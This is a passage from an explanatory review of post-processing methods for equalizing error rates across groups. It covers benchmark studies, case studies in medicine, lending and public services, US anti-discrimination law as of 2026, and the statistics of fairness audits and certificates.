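In the census runs, they trained the models on 60% of the records. They used another 20% to unprocess all 1,000 models, pick the most accurate one and post-process it to every tolerance in steps of 0.01. They made the final comparison on the remaining 20%, *held-out data* that had played no part in these choices. In all 11 runs, the post-processed versions of that single model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within statistical error.

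On three of the five census tasks with four groups, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with the help of one of the other fairness methods. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be one reason, since some of these methods take at least ten times as long to train. The results support looking for the best scores by any means and then setting the groups' thresholds at the end. Solving the linear program for the thresholds usually takes a few seconds.

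The result agrees with the 2016 theorem that post-processing an ideal score is optimal. Cruz and Hardt think that the best models for tabular data probably produce scores close to the true probabilities. That would explain why the failures that Woodworth and colleagues constructed did not appear.

Some of the runs were easier tests than others. With only two racial groups, the most accurate models for predicting changes of address and employment had gaps below 0.01 before any correction, so there was almost nothing to fix. On the medical survey, the margins of error were wide, so the test could have missed a small advantage for another method. Cruz and Hardt could also only include methods that had usable public software.

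They left images and text to future work. Their explanation may not hold for such data, because a model that reads CVs or X-rays may produce scores much further from the true probabilities. A language model that only answers yes or no to each application would add another problem, since correcting a yes/no prediction can give far worse results than correcting a score.

Cruz and Hardt's work shows how to equalize error rates with the least loss of accuracy. They state that it adds nothing to the debate about whether anyone should equalize them.

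### When the correction widens a gap

Ordinary users of the method may not get the results that a careful benchmark shows it can achieve. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to eight prediction tasks in criminal justice, income, law school admissions, lending, health care and education. Two of the tasks use the same law school records, so the data come from seven independent sources. Narla tested two or three models per task, for a total of 21 combinations of model and task, and applied demographic parity and equalized odds separately to each.

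Under demographic parity, the result depended on how unequal the decisions were initially. In 14 combinations, the groups' rates of positive predictions differed by more than 20 percentage points, and the correction narrowed the gap in nine of them. In four combinations, the rates differed by less than 5 points, and the correction widened the gap in three. The remaining three combinations, all from the medical survey, were in between, and the gap narrowed in two.

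Very small racial groups explain four of the five high-disparity failures. These came from the COMPAS and income data, where Narla measured the gap between the most and least favoured racial groups, regardless of group size. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When a group has one member, its rate is either 0% or 100%, and that person can determine the whole gap. Narla repeated the measurement using only groups with at least 30 test records, which still covered more than 99% of the people. The correction then narrowed the gap for every model on both datasets. For one income model, the gap had grown from 30 to 37 points in the original measurement, but it shrank to 8 points when only the larger groups were counted.

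The fifth failure involved a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on data about students' mathematics results. Narla had fitted the thresholds to the records used to train the model. The forest was right about all of those records, so its scores on them did not show how it would perform on new students. The correction widened the gap from 24 points to 36. When Narla instead chose the thresholds on records that the model had not seen, the gap fell to less than 1 point. The same change fixed a random forest on the medical data. Fairlearn's own examples fit the thresholds to the training records, so other users could easily make this mistake.

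There is weaker evidence that the correction harms decisions that are already nearly equal. The three gaps grew by about 0.1, 1 and 2 percentage points, and they come from two lending datasets whose groups are income bands and types of business rather than races or sexes. Narla's advice to measure the gap before correcting it is still sensible, because a correction has drawbacks even when it works.

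The consumer lending data show how much harm the correction can do. Before the correction, one model predicted default for under 4% of borrowers in every income band. It flagged the poorest quarter 2.8 times as often as the richest, a gap of only about 2 percentage points. The correction brought the ratio close to 1 by raising predicted defaults to about 40% of borrowers in every band, twice the share who actually defaulted. A lender that followed these predictions would refuse ten times as many people as before, including many of the poor borrowers the correction was supposed to protect.

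The fairness constraint may not have caused the whole increase. Narla's corrected models maximize balanced accuracy, which gives more weight to defaulters, who are the minority, while the original models used the standard threshold. Narla did not test the new objective without the constraint, so the study cannot separate the two effects. The same problem affects its figures for how much the corrections reduce accuracy.

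The equalized odds correction reduced the gap in error rates in 15 of the 21 combinations and increased it in 6. It worked best on the law school data, where one model's gap fell from 53 percentage points to less than 1. Three of the six increases were in random forests, and two were in the agricultural lending models, where one gap rose from 7 to 18 percentage points. Success on one criterion did not predict success on the other. For one model on the medical survey, for example, the demographic parity correction removed 81% of the gap in positive predictions, but the equalized odds correction removed only 12% of the gap in error rates.

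Narla's results are consistent with Cruz and Hardt's. Cruz and Hardt fitted their thresholds to records that the models had not seen, and every racial group in their census data was large. When Narla took either precaution under demographic parity, the large gaps that had seemed to grow shrank instead.

### Models trained on privacy-protected data

Organizations that cannot share personal records sometimes publish artificial ones with similar statistics, generated under differential privacy. The noise this adds can distort the data on small groups in particular, so a model trained on the artificial records may treat those groups worse. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested which kind of fairness method works best on such data.

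The experiments used two income datasets, the COMPAS data, and an artificial dataset with built-in bias. They covered three types of model trained at 12 levels of privacy. The strictest level allows one person's record to change the probability of any output by at most about 5%. The experiments compared eight fairness methods, including the 2016 equalized odds algorithm, and measured all results on real held-out records. Each was repeated 20 times.

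Compared with training on the artificial data alone, adding a fairness method reduced the gap in true positive rates between the groups by 12 percentage points on average, and the gap in acceptance rates by 9 points. But the gap in overall accuracy grew by 2 points, so a developer who cares most about equal accuracy across groups would conclude that the methods do not work.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that post-processing gave the best balance of fairness and predictive performance, measured by how far each result was from a perfect predictor with no fairness gap. Post-processing came closer than methods that alter the training data in 73% of comparisons, and closer than methods that alter the training procedure in 79%. They argue that post-processing does better because it works directly on the model's predictions, while the other methods have to learn a correction from noisy records.

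Post-processing also had an advantage over the other methods, because it used real records to fit the correction. When Angelozzi and Arcolezi fitted it to privacy-protected records instead, their conclusions did not change.

The average differences in distance were small, at 0.02 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each comparison also used the better result from two post-processing methods, the 2016 algorithm and one that changes decisions near the threshold to favour the disadvantaged group, so the figures support post-processing in general more than the 2016 algorithm. Angelozzi and Arcolezi did not unprocess the models, so they compared methods that reached different levels of fairness. They also did not measure the gap in false positive rates, so their results bear on equal opportunity but not on full equalized odds.

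### The people missing from the records

Held-out data can show how much of a gap remains after a correction and how much the correction reduces accuracy. But both figures apply only to people whose outcomes are in the records. The consumer and agricultural lending data in Narla's study contain loans that lenders made, and nobody knows whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

These missing outcomes can hide a large gap. Suppose 100 applicants in each group would repay a loan, and a lender's old policy gave loans to 90 of them in group 0 and 60 in group 1. Only those 150 people appear in the records as repayers. A new rule accepts 72 of the 90 and 48 of the 60, which is 80% in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity on the records. If it also refuses everyone the old policy refused, its true positive rates among all applicants who would repay are 72% and 48%. Neither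 testing on held-out records nor collecting more records under the old policy would reveal this gap, because both would still lack outcomes for the applicants that policy refused.

The 2003 credit scores partly avoid the problem. A default on any account counts, so the data include outcomes for people a particular lender would have refused, provided another lender had given them credit. But this means the outcome is no longer repayment of the loan in question.

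A lender could fill the gap by making some loans at random to applicants it would normally refuse. That would reveal their repayment rate, and tracking their scores afterwards would replace the assumed score changes with observed ones. But some of those borrowers would default and be worse off for having taken part. The objection is stronger in other settings. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of deciding bail by coin flip.

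## Evidence from lending, medicine and public services

Post-processing equalizes error rates between groups, measured against the recorded outcome. Before a bank, a hospital or a city can use it, someone must decide which outcome to use as Y, which groups to compare and which type of error causes the harm, and the choices that suit lending rarely suit other fields.

| Decision | Outcome in the records | Outcome that matters | Error that hurts the person |
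|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Default on any account | Repayment of this loan | Refusing someone who would repay, or lending to someone who would default |
| Extra medical care | Cost of past care | Illness | Leaving out someone who is ill |
| Tutoring | Failing a course | Whether the student would fail without a tutor | No tutor for a student who needs one |
| Release before trial | Rearrest | Whether the defendant would be rearrested if released | Jailing someone harmless |
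| Welfare check | Past investigations | Whether the application is in order | Investigating an honest applicant |

Y = 1 marks the people with a claim to the positive decision, even if the outcome it records is bad. In a care programme the positive decision is extra care, so Y = 1 marks the people who are ill.

### Predicting the wrong outcome

The best-known case of a badly chosen Y comes from American medicine. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals use to pick patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex needs. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* says the algorithm reached more than 70 million people in the United States. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used the prediction as a measure of need. As *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized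 Health Care Service* explains, spending generally rises with illness but also depends on access to care. Black patients had less access, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients and they got lower scores.

Black and white patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score went on to cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic selection into the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this difference would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

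Equalizing error rates would not have fixed this. In an invented example, a programme considers two groups, each with 200 ill patients. In group 0, 160 of them have high costs. In group 1, where people find it harder to see a doctor, only 80 do. Nobody who is well has high costs. The programme accepts 75% of the high-cost patients in each group and nobody else, which satisfies equalized odds exactly, with cost as Y. It therefore accepts 120 ill patients from group 0 and 60 from group 1, or 60% and 30% of those who need care. Predicting cost perfectly would not close the gap either, since the programme would then reach 80% of the ill patients in group 0 and 40% in group 1.

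An auditor with only scores, groups and costs could not have found the problem, because nothing in them looked wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by also examining the patients' chronic conditions. They worked with the manufacturer to change the algorithm's target from cost alone to both health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the numbers may differ elsewhere.

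*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* classifies the case as label bias, the use of a biased stand-in for the outcome one would ideally predict, and suggests asking about it at the design stage. Diagnosed chronic conditions are a better measure of need than cost, but they probably still understate illness in the group with less access to care, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis.

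### Outcomes that a decision has changed

The relevant outcome may be missing from the records. A lender does not learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a hospital that treats a patient does not learn what would have happened without treatment. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) argue that error rates computed from observed outcomes can mislead whenever the prediction is meant to guide an intervention that changes the outcome.

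Their example is a school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. Consider 100 students in a minority group and 100 in the majority who would all fail without a tutor. In the past, 60 of the minority students and 40 of the majority students got one. If tutoring always works, the district records 40 failures in the minority group and 60 in the majority group. The district then builds a tool that flags 80% of recorded failures and 10% of recorded passes in both groups, so the tool satisfies ordinary equalized odds.

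Among the students who need a tutor, the tool flags 38 in the minority group (32 of the recorded failures and 6 of the passes) and 52 in the majority. If the district gives tutors only to flagged students, help for the minority group falls from 60 students to 38, while help for the majority rises from 40 to 52. This happens because the students whom tutors helped in the past look safe to the tool. Even if tutoring doesn't always work, the minority group loses out at these assignment rates once tutoring rescues about half of the students who would otherwise fail.

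Mishler and colleagues replace the observed outcome Y with Y⁰, the outcome that would have occurred without the intervention. *Counterfactual equalized odds* requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same Y⁰. In the tutoring case, the tool would have to flag the same share of each group's students who would fail without help, whether or not they got help in the past.

Since nobody observes Y⁰ for people who received the intervention, the method has to estimate it. It fits two models. One gives m, the expected outcome without the intervention for someone with a given group, features and score. The other gives e, the chance that such a person received the intervention. With D = 1 for people who received it and D = 0 for the rest, each person then gets the value

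m + (1 − D) / (1 − e) × (Y − m)

For a student who had a tutor, this is m. For a student who did not, it is m adjusted by the difference between the actual and expected results. This adjustment is given more weight when more of the similar students had tutors, because the untutored student has to represent them too. If 40% of similar students had a tutor, the adjustment is multiplied by 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

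These values replace Y in the linear program from the 2016 method. The error in the final estimate depends on the product of the two models' errors, so both models need only be moderately accurate.

The estimates rest on three assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm: one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and every kind of person had some chance of going without the intervention. In lending, the last assumption is instead that every kind of applicant had some chance of getting a loan, because the outcome appears only when the lender makes one. If a bank's officers have sometimes approved and sometimes refused similar applicants, the bank could use the approved ones to estimate whether the others would have repaid. If it has always refused everyone below a score of 600, it has no comparable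 borrowers to base an estimate on, and statistical adjustment cannot make up for their absence.

Mishler and colleagues tried the method on the records of 5,278 Broward County defendants who had COMPAS scores. They counted defendants as released if they left jail within three days of arrest, and allowed gaps of up to 5 percentage points.

| | Black defendants: before / after | White defendants: before / after |
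|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk, among those who would not reoffend if released | 43% / 39% | 24% / 42% |
| Labelled low-risk, among those who would reoffend if released | 30% / 36% | 53% / 41% |

The correction changed 9% of the labels and raised the error rate from 36% to 39%. It met the standard it was given, but it closed the gap in false alarms almost entirely by raising the rate for white defendants. The rate for harmless black defendants fell by only 4 points. The levelling-down objection applies here too, and in this setting a false alarm may put someone in jail. Weighting false alarms more heavily could have led to a different correction. Mishler and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration and draw no strong conclusions about COMPAS, because the only background features they had were sex, age, prior crimes and the degree of the charge.

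The effect of those weights is clearer in their other dataset, which covers more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers decide whether to investigate each call, and the outcome is another call about the family within six months. The original predictor's error rates already differed little between black and white cases. When a missed case counted more than twice as much as a needless investigation, the corrected rule flagged every family. When a needless investigation counted more than 1.5 times as much as a missed case, it flagged almost none. Both rules satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, but neither helps a worker choose which calls to investigate. The correction could use only a yes/no prediction, and Mishler and colleagues say training a fair predictor from the start would have been preferable here.

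Also, in all these settings, a person sees the prediction and then makes the decision. Equal error rates in a risk label lead to equal error rates in jailing only if judges mostly follow the label, or if whatever else they consider is unrelated to race among defendants with the same Y⁰. Mishler and colleagues cite some evidence that judges have little trust in such predictions.

### Separate thresholds in hospitals and public programmes

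New York City's public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, has tested threshold adjustment on two models in its electronic medical record, one that predicts urgent visits for asthma and one that predicts unplanned readmissions. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025) compared the models' false negative rates by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. The false negative rate is the share of patients who had a visit or readmission that the model failed to predict. Equalizing false negative rates also equalizes true positive rates, so this was a test of equal opportunity.

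The worst gaps were between racial and ethnic groups in the asthma model, and between patients with different kinds of insurance in the readmission model. A hospital that had checked only race, because the fairness literature mostly discusses race, would have missed the worst gaps in the readmission model.

Mackin and colleagues counted a correction as successful if every subgroup's gap was below 5 percentage points, accuracy fell by less than 10% and the number of alerts changed by less than 20%. Adjusting the threshold for each subgroup met all three conditions, but reject option classification, which changes decisions only for people whose scores are near the threshold, did not. The limit on alerts, which the 2016 method lacks, is sensible because each alert takes staff time, and staff would probably stop paying attention to a model that doubled the number of alerts.

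Hospitals also have a practical reason to prefer adjusting thresholds, because they often buy their models from the supplier of their record system and cannot retrain them. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, on treatment for opioid addiction, recommends post-processing in this situation. The paper recommends methods that alter the data or the training when an organization controls its own model.

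In 2021, Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani reported on public-policy projects in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. In each project, an agency had far fewer places than people who might need them. Rodolfa and colleagues kept the total number of places fixed and set a separate cut-off for each group, so that the programme would reach the same share of those in need in each group. Disparities fell substantially, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

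A small example suggests why reaching the same share of people in need in each group can reduce the total reached only slightly. Suppose a programme has 200 places, and ranking everyone together gives 150 to group 0 and 50 to group 1. The programme reaches 90 of the 300 people in need in group 0 (30%) and 20 of the 100 in group 1 (20%). If 20 places move from group 0 to group 1, the people who lose them are the lowest-ranked of those selected from group 0, and perhaps 8 are in need. The people who gain them were just below the cut-off, and perhaps 7 are in need. The programme now reaches 27% of those in need in each group, and 109 people in need in total instead of 110. The reduction is small because people near a common cut-off have similar chances of being in need, whichever group they belong to. Closing a larger gap reduces the total more, because it means selecting people much further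 down one group's list.

The number of places is fixed, so each place that group 0 loses goes to someone in group 1. The levelling-down objection is therefore weaker here than in lending.

Both studies used past records to measure whom a model would have selected. They did not measure whether fewer patients ended up in an emergency room or fewer tenants in unsafe housing. Those outcomes depend on whether the help works and whether staff act on the list.

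### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam used its model, Smart Check, in live decisions. The model scored applications for welfare benefits, and city staff looked more closely at the ones it flagged. According to its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city trained it on historical data and used 15 data points about each application. The harmful error is investigating someone whose application is in order. In the 2016 paper's terms, Y = 1 means the application is in order and the positive decision is not to investigate. Equal opportunity would therefore mean that applicants whose applications are in order are equally likely to avoid investigation in every group.

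Early tests showed bias, and the city revised the model. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a post on the consultant's blog The Digital Speaker, identifies the correction as reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. In its standard form, reweighting makes group and outcome independent in the training data. For example, if caseworkers had flagged 30% of 400 past applications from migrants and 15% of 600 from everyone else, each flagged migrant would count as 0.7 of a case and each flagged non-migrant as 1.4. Both groups would then have a weighted rate of 21%, and a model trained on these records would be less likely to associate migrants with flags.

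The register lists equal treatment among the pilot's advantages, based on the city's analysis of bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. The city then ran the pilot on real applications. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. According to the Pulitzer Center's summary of their investigation, published in 2025, the city found that the system was still neither fair nor effective. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that this ultimately led the city to scrap the system. According to The Digital Speaker, the first model had wrongly singled out migrants and men, while the corrected one singled out Dutch nationals and women.

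Amsterdam did not use post-processing, so its failure is not direct evidence against the 2016 method. Reweighting influences error rates only indirectly, through what the model learns, whereas separate thresholds set them exactly on the records at hand. But both techniques depend on new applicants resembling the people in those records and on past investigations being a fair guide to who should be investigated. If either condition fails, thresholds that equalized error rates during development can leave a gap between groups once the system is in use. Amsterdam did well to run a pilot, check the results for bias and stop.

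### Whether separate thresholds are legal in the United States

American discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of claim. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral-looking policy that harms one group disproportionately and has no adequate justification. A lender that uses post-processing would refuse one applicant and accept another with the same score because they belong to different groups, even if its aim is to reduce a disparity.

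The main federal law on discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. In its 2026 final rule amending that regulation, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the CFPB states that directly considering a protected characteristic when evaluating an application would typically be disparate treatment. An American lender that used the race-specific thresholds Hardt and colleagues calculated for the 2003 credit scores would therefore probably be breaking the law.

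Exceptions in the Act let lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system and offer special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Under the earlier rules, such a programme could require its participants to share a characteristic such as race. The 2026 rule narrows this exception by adding prohibitions and conditions for programmes run by for-profit companies.

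Employers face an even more explicit obstacle, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has since 1991 forbidden them to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Whether every hiring algorithm is such a test is arguable, but a separate threshold for each group is very close to what the provision describes. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Court held that the city could discard the results on racial grounds only if it had strong evidence that using them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

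Until recently, federal law also gave lenders a reason to look for disparities in all their lending. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces Regulation B's "effects test" (its name for disparate impact) back to 1977. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB's rule followed in April 2026 and took effect on July 21. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by then the agency had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

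The CFPB's argument is mainly about ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, which both contain phrases about the effects of an action, such as "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB finds no such phrase in ECOA. Opponents reply that Congress wrote ECOA soon after the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in employment, and that committee reports from 1975 and 1976 refer to that decision. They also argue that intent is hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most opposed to the change.

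The agency fears that the threat of disparate-impact claims leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies, which it regards as contrary to the purpose of the Act. On this view, a lender that chose a model because it narrowed a racial gap could be open to criticism, even if the model did not use race as an input.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that, after the change, lenders can still be liable for disparate impact in home mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and under state laws that recognize it. The change will likely have its largest effects on credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some small-business credit. Employers also remain liable under Title VII, because an executive order can change what federal agencies enforce but cannot repeal a statute.

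The rule may not last, because the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued over it in May 2026. According to a later post by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027. An appeal is likely whoever wins. As of December 2026, federal law bars an American lender outside the mortgage market from using race in its decisions, but no federal regulator objects if the lender's neutral model has unequal effects. The lender can still use equal opportunity as a measurement, but setting separate thresholds by race is a serious legal risk.

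### Methods that hide the group from the decision

Some researchers have tried to avoid the conflict by using the protected attribute, A, only during training. The finished model does not use an applicant's group as an input, so it formally treats everyone alike, but it has been trained to produce more equal results across groups. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) call these methods disparate learning processes and argue that they are worse than using group membership openly. They accept that the approach seems to fit *Ricci*, because it resembles designing a fairer test in advance rather than changing the results afterwards.

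Lipton and colleagues' argument starts from redundant encodings, in which other features reveal a person's group. If these features reveal the group completely, a flexible model can reconstruct it and in effect apply a separate threshold to each group. They see no reason why this should be less legally suspect than using the group directly. If the features reveal the group only in part, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

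They illustrate this with simulated hiring data in which past decisions depended only on work experience. Men average 11 years and women 5, and women tend to have longer hair. An unconstrained model is 96% accurate and hires women at 26% of the rate for men. A disparate learning process nearly equalizes the hiring rates, but it does so by rewarding long hair, which lowers its accuracy to 74%. It rejects several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the unconstrained model would have hired, and it accepts some long-haired men with too little experience.

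Real features produce a milder version of the same effect. Lipton and colleagues took records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science and simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. After training with a disparate learning process, the model rejected 43 test applicants whom it would otherwise have accepted, including five women whose other features were more typical of men. Women's acceptance rate reached 77.6% of men's. With separate thresholds for men and women, it reached 78.3% of men's at the same accuracy, and about 100% with a further loss of accuracy of less than one percentage point.

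The advantage of thresholds is simple to prove. Suppose two rules accept the same number of people from each group, and one accepts those with the highest chance of success. The other rule must pass over someone for a member of the same group with a lower chance, and swapping those two people raises the expected accuracy. Thresholds also keep the order within each group, and an organization can require that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place. These experiments concern demographic parity, not equal opportunity, but the optimality theorem for the 2016 method also leads to one threshold per group.

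The law therefore discourages the most accurate and most easily explained version of the correction. An applicant can see that a threshold differs by race and object to it, but would find it much harder to discover that a model had lowered their score because they have short hair.

### What practitioners have to work with

In 2019 Kenneth Holstein and colleagues published interviews with 35 practitioners in commercial machine learning and a survey of 267 more. Many teams had no demographic data about individuals, so they could not use auditing methods that require it. Teams also wanted guidance specific to their application and help collecting better data, whereas researchers had concentrated on algorithms for existing datasets.

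Later interviews found that the difficulty starts even earlier, when teams compare their systems' performance across groups, which they must do before any correction. In a study published in 2022, Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams struggled to choose a performance measure, decide which groups mattered and find data for testing. The 2016 algorithm takes such choices as inputs, in the form of Y, A and the costs of error. The teams also had little contact with domain experts or the people their systems affected, and business priorities favoured customers over marginalized groups.

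Regulation B generally forbids American lenders to ask about race outside mortgage lending, but they can estimate it from names and addresses, a technique known as proxy analysis. In comments on the 2026 rule, several lenders' representatives asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could continue using it, since other federal and state laws still require them to check for disparate impact. Such estimates may be good enough to reveal a gap in a large portfolio, but they are a poor basis for deciding which threshold to apply to one applicant.

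Hospitals are freer to record race, but they often record it poorly. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* analyses responses from 42 health organizations and individuals, who reported that data on race and ethnicity were incomplete or inconsistently defined. One insurer wrote that it used algorithms in almost every part of its business.

Errors in recorded group membership can undo a correction without anyone noticing. Suppose a programme accepts 75% of the group 1 members who need care when it applies group 1's threshold, but would accept only 60% of them under group 0's threshold. If the records wrongly place a fifth of group 1 in group 0, the programme accepts 72% of the group 1 members in need. The misclassified people bear the entire shortfall, and a check that uses the same records will miss it.

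There is also little guidance on what to check. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* finds no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models already in use for bias. The New York hospitals responded by writing their own playbook for organizations with few resources. Their limits on the gap, the lost accuracy and the change in alerts are local judgements about what patients and staff can tolerate, and a bank or a welfare office would have to set its own.

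## Audits and certificates: what can be guaranteed about a deployed model

Hardt and colleagues treat the joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes as known. An auditor has only a sample from that distribution, and the sample does not include the people a deployed model will score in the future.

### What a sample can establish

Woodworth and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm from a finite sample that error rates are exactly equal in the population. Often the observed rates can't even be equal in the sample. If it contains two repayers from group 0 and three from group 1, the observed true positive rate is 0, 1/2 or 1 in group 0 and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in group 1. The two rates match only if the lender accepts all five repayers or none.

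Woodworth and colleagues therefore test for approximate equality. The auditor chooses a gap α that would be unacceptable, measures the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates, and flags the model if either is above α/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test passes a model whose rates are exactly equal and flags one with a gap of α or more, as long as the number of records n satisfies

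n > 16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × s)

where s is the share of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome. If α and δ are both 0.05 and s is 2%, this requires about 2.1 million records. A model whose true gap is between zero and α may get either result.

The formula gives a sample size that is always large enough, but a smaller one is often sufficient. If rates are near 70% and the comparison group is large, about 1,300 people in the smallest class keep the sampling error within 2.5 points 95% of the time. If that class makes up 2% of the records, the audit needs about 65,000 records. Many audits are far smaller. With 100 qualified people in one group and 1,000 in the other, the margin of error is about 9 points, so an audit could measure no gap when the true gap is 9 points.

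The tolerance applies to rates within each class, not to shares of all applicants. If repayers in group 1 made up 0.5% of applicants, a lender could refuse every one of them and still fall well within a tolerance of 5% of all applicants.

Small samples can also exaggerate a gap, because auditors usually report its size regardless of which group is ahead, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, consider a model that accepts exactly half of the relevant people in both groups. They calculate that an audit of 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other would report a gap of about 2 percentage points on average.

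### What a certificate adds

A *fairness certificate* is a proof or statistical guarantee that a stated model meets a stated fairness criterion on a stated population. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, contrast auditing with verification. An auditor searches for a violation but may miss one, whereas a verifier tries to prove that none exists within a specified domain.

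FairSquare, a verifier from 2017, takes a model and a probability distribution that describes the population. It fills the region of accepted applicants with non-overlapping boxes whose probabilities it can calculate, which gives lower and upper bounds on each group's acceptance rate. More boxes bring the bounds closer together. If the bounds are 54% and 57% for group 0 and 52% and 55% for group 1, FairSquare has proved, without examining any applicants, that the gap is at most 5 points.

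Such a proof has no sampling error, but it applies to the described population, which may differ from the people who actually apply for loans. Formal verification is also difficult for large models. VeriFair, from 2019, scales better because it samples from the model and the population, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. All of these tools can verify only the criterion they are given, and the ancestry and wealth scenarios showed that a lender can meet equalized odds and still treat people unfairly.

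### Certifying the data instead of the model

Outsiders often can't see the algorithm, so *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposes certifying the data it uses. In the paper's example, an employer, Alice, selects applicants with a secret algorithm that doesn't use the protected attribute. Bob has to check that it complies with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, under which the minority's selection rate should be above 80% of the majority's. If Bob can't predict an applicant's group from the other columns, no algorithm that uses only those columns can favour one group by much. This is the formal basis of co-author Suresh Venkatasubramanian's test for redundant encodings.

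They measure Bob's success with the *balanced error rate*, the average of the error rates in the two groups, which is 50% for guessing. Suppose Alice selects 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, exactly at the limit. Bob could guess "majority" for everyone she selects and "minority" for everyone else. He would be wrong about 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, a balanced error rate of 45%. In general, if Alice selects a share β of the minority and breaks the 80% rule, this guess has a balanced error rate of at most

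1/2 − β/8

If no predictor can get its error down to 45%, no decision rule that selects 40% of the minority can violate the 80% rule. The certificate covers every decision based on those columns, including decisions about outcomes that nobody has thought of predicting yet.

It weakens quickly as β falls. If Alice selects 4% of the minority, Bob has to rule out every predictor with a balanced error rate of 49.5% or less, and 49.5% is almost the same as guessing. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a high balanced error rate alone rules out nothing. A rule that selects one in 10,000 of the majority and nobody from the minority has a balanced error rate of 49.995%.

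A clean result may also mean only that Bob's classifier is poor, since Feldman and colleagues note that a better classifier makes the test more sensitive. And because the certificate concerns selection rates, it allows very unequal true positive rates, as demographic parity does.

### Algorithms that may return no model

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), argue that the designer of a learning algorithm should bear the burden of preventing harm, because many of its users are experts in other fields. The user only has to supply a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, and a probability, δ. For equal opportunity with a tolerance of 5 points, g is the gap in true positive rates minus 0.05. The designer must then ensure that

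Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the training data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns.

To achieve this, the algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses one part to choose a model that should be accurate and likely to pass a safety test. It uses the other part to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

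An audit may refuse to certify a model because there is too little data rather than because the model is unfair. With 1,000 qualified people in each group and rates near 70%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a model with a measured gap below 1 point would pass a 5-point test. With 100 people in one group and 1,000 in the other, the margin is 9 points, and even a model with a measured gap of zero would fail.

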